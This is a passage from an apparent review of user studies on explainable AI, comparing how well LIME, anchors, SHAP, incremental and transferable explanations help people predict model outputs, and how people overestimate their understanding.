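Hase and Bansal required a prediction for every input, and anchors lost most of their advantage. They tested 32 trained undergraduates on film reviews and income data, and compared each person's accuracy before and after seeing explanations. On the income data, LIME raised accuracy by 11 percentage points, from an average of about 71%. Anchors raised it by 5 points, which could have been chance. On film reviews, neither method raised it by more than 2 points. These figures combine both versions of the test. In forward simulation alone, LIME raised accuracy by 5.7 points and anchors by 0.9, with margins of error of 9 to 10 points, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

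The results of the two studies are easier to reconcile if we count each "I don't know" from Ribeiro and colleagues' students as a guess with a 50% chance of being right. The students' overall accuracy on the tabular models would then have been roughly as follows.

| Task | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Income, one explanation | 66% | 72% |
| Income, two explanations | 81% | 73% |
| Rearrest, one explanation | 77% | 62% |
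| Rearrest, two explanations | 64% | 71% |

Each method would have won twice. A test that forces people to answer can't measure the benefit of knowing when to abstain.

In one of Hase and Bansal's examples, the anchor for a positive prediction was the single word "bittersweet", and the altered review replaced it with "teary". The anchor no longer applied, so it didn't help people predict that the model's output would change to negative.

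Memory also affects whether people can apply an explanation. In the forward test, Hase and Bansal's participants could not look back at the explained examples while predicting, and some said they found it hard to remember what they had learned. *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023) used a similar procedure, with 20 examples to learn from and 10 new reviews to predict, and the explanations barely changed accuracy.

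Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, measured the effect of memory directly. They gave 340 people a decision tree, a list of linear weights or a mixture of the two. Both kinds of explanation covered the whole model, so people didn't have to work out where an explanation applied. The table shows how often people predicted the model's output correctly.

| Data | Rules visible | Rules hidden | Weights visible | Weights hidden |
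|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 78.7% | 63.9% | 65.6% | no significant change |
| Wine | 74.8% | 63.9% | no significant change | 72.3% |

People with rules did much worse when they had to rely on memory, while people with weights did about equally well either way. Neither format is best for every model. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that rules suited the mushroom data because it was less linear and its tree was slightly smaller.

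### A general explanation with adjustments

Instead of asking people to generalise from separate cases, one can give them a general explanation and tell them how it changes for unusual cases. Bo, Hao and Lim (2024), in *Incremental XAI*, tested this with a model that predicts house prices from four features. They compared four kinds of linear explanation:

- **Global** explanations use the same weights for every house.
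- **Subglobal** explanations use one set of weights for houses under 2,500 square feet and another for larger ones.
- **Incremental** explanations give the weights for smaller houses and the amounts to add for larger ones. For example, an extra thousand square feet adds $95,000 to the price of a smaller house, and $120,000 more than that to the price of a larger one.
- **Local** explanations come from LIME, with new weights for each house.

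The incremental method sets as many adjustments as possible to zero, so that people have fewer numbers to learn. This makes it slightly less accurate than two independent sets of weights.

Each of 160 participants saw one kind of explanation and predicted the model's price for 30 houses. For each house, they first predicted without the explanation, using what they had learned from earlier houses. They then predicted again with the explanation before seeing the model's price.

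When people could see the explanation, their average error was $145,100 in the global group and $66,000 in the other three. Without it, the errors rose to $270,100 and $172,600. Even the lower figure is large, since the average house cost about $590,000.

Overall, the local group did about as well as the subglobal and incremental groups. But on larger houses, when people couldn't see the explanation, its error was about $105,000 higher than theirs. People in the local group apparently could not work out from many separate sets of weights how the model treated larger houses, even though LIME's explanations were the most accurate of the four for the houses they were made for. Their average error was $32,400, compared with $53,800 for the incremental explanations.

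The incremental and subglobal groups were about equally accurate, so the gain on larger houses seems to come from dividing the houses into two regions. The adjustments mainly saved time. People in the incremental and global groups took about 47 seconds per prediction, compared with 56 seconds in the other two groups.

The evidence on memory is weaker. When people tried to reproduce the weights, the groups did about equally well on all but the constant term, where the incremental group's error was $456,000 lower than the global and local groups'. The groups rated helpfulness and ease similarly, despite the large differences in accuracy. Another 336 people failed the screening questions, so the results apply to people who are comfortable multiplying weights by values.

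### From one task to a related task

People may also apply an explanation to a different model that does a similar job. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *Transferable XAI*, gave 400 people explanations of one task and tested them on both that task and a related one. One pair of tasks concerned the risks of diabetes and heart disease, and the other concerned the levels of fine and coarse particles in the air.

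For the second task, people saw no explanation, the explanation of the first task again, a separate explanation, or a transferable one. The transferable explanation lists the first task's weights and a multiplier for each. For example, when the task changes from diabetes to heart disease, age becomes 1.6 times as influential, while the effect of blood sugar reverses and becomes about a fifth as strong.

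On the air pollution tasks, the group given the transferable explanation made the smallest errors on the second task and best judged how much the weights differed between tasks. But it did not recall the second task's weights significantly better than the group given a separate explanation. In interviews, people who had no explanation for the second task tended to reuse the weights from the first, which is the same mistake as applying a local explanation to inputs too far from the one it explains.

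In another experiment, 222 people had to switch to a different set of features, such as height and weight instead of body mass index and blood pressure. The transferable explanation used a grid to convert between the features. On the health task, it did not help people predict from the new features, or recall how much each one counted, any better than a separate explanation did, but it did help them understand how the two sets were related. Some interviewees without a technical background could not follow the grid.

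Wang and colleagues measured people's errors against the explanation's prediction, not the model's. Their results therefore show how well people learned the explanations. Even someone who perfectly learned an inaccurate explanation would get a perfect score. Neither experiment included local explanations.

### Overestimating one's understanding

People often think they understand how something works until they have to explain it, a bias that psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for this bias in people who had seen SHAP explanations of a model that predicts loan defaults. They supervised 40 participants by video and recruited another 107 online, most of whom had little practical knowledge of AI.

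Participants explored a table of 16 loan applications, with colours showing each feature's SHAP score. They could load other applications or invent their own. They then wrote down how the model worked, answered eight prediction questions and saw their results. After each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7, where 4 meant knowing the relative importance of the features and 7 meant also knowing the effects of individual values and possible interactions.

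| Average | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before SHAP | not measured | 4.33 |
| Rating after exploring SHAP | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Rating after writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Rating after the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Rating after seeing the results | 3.73 | 3.64 |
| Correct answers out of 8 | 2.85 | 2.66 |

Guessing would give about 1.9 correct answers, so people had learned something, but much less than they thought. 63% of the supervised group and 72% of the online group lowered their ratings between exploring the explanations and seeing their results. Answering the questions didn't lower the average rating significantly in either group. Writing an explanation lowered it significantly only in the supervised group, whose members spent more time writing.

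Everyone had seen SHAP scores before taking the test, so the study doesn't show whether the scores helped people predict. But it shows that higher ratings after an explanation are weak evidence of understanding. The online group's average rating rose significantly after people saw the scores, but by the end it was lower than before they saw them.

Six participants thought aloud, and their comments suggest where the errors came from. They often built general rules from a few striking cases. One concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risks, but missed that gender also affected those predictions. Some assumed that a feature always affected predictions in the same direction, and some found it hard to judge when an unusual case justified a general conclusion.

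Explanations can also distract people from simple patterns. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023), blurring an image did not change a classifier's output if that output was already negative. Of the people who saw no explanations, 83.3% described this pattern, compared with 12.5% and 33.3% in two groups that saw explanations.

Local explanations did better in the house-price study, probably in part because participants saw the model's answer after every prediction and could correct their mistakes. They also received weights that they could multiply by a new house's features. SHAP scores aren't slopes, so people can't reuse them this way. Some of Chromik and colleagues' participants asked for groups of similar applications in which the features had consistent effects. These would be similar to the two groups of houses that helped people predict the prices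 of larger houses.
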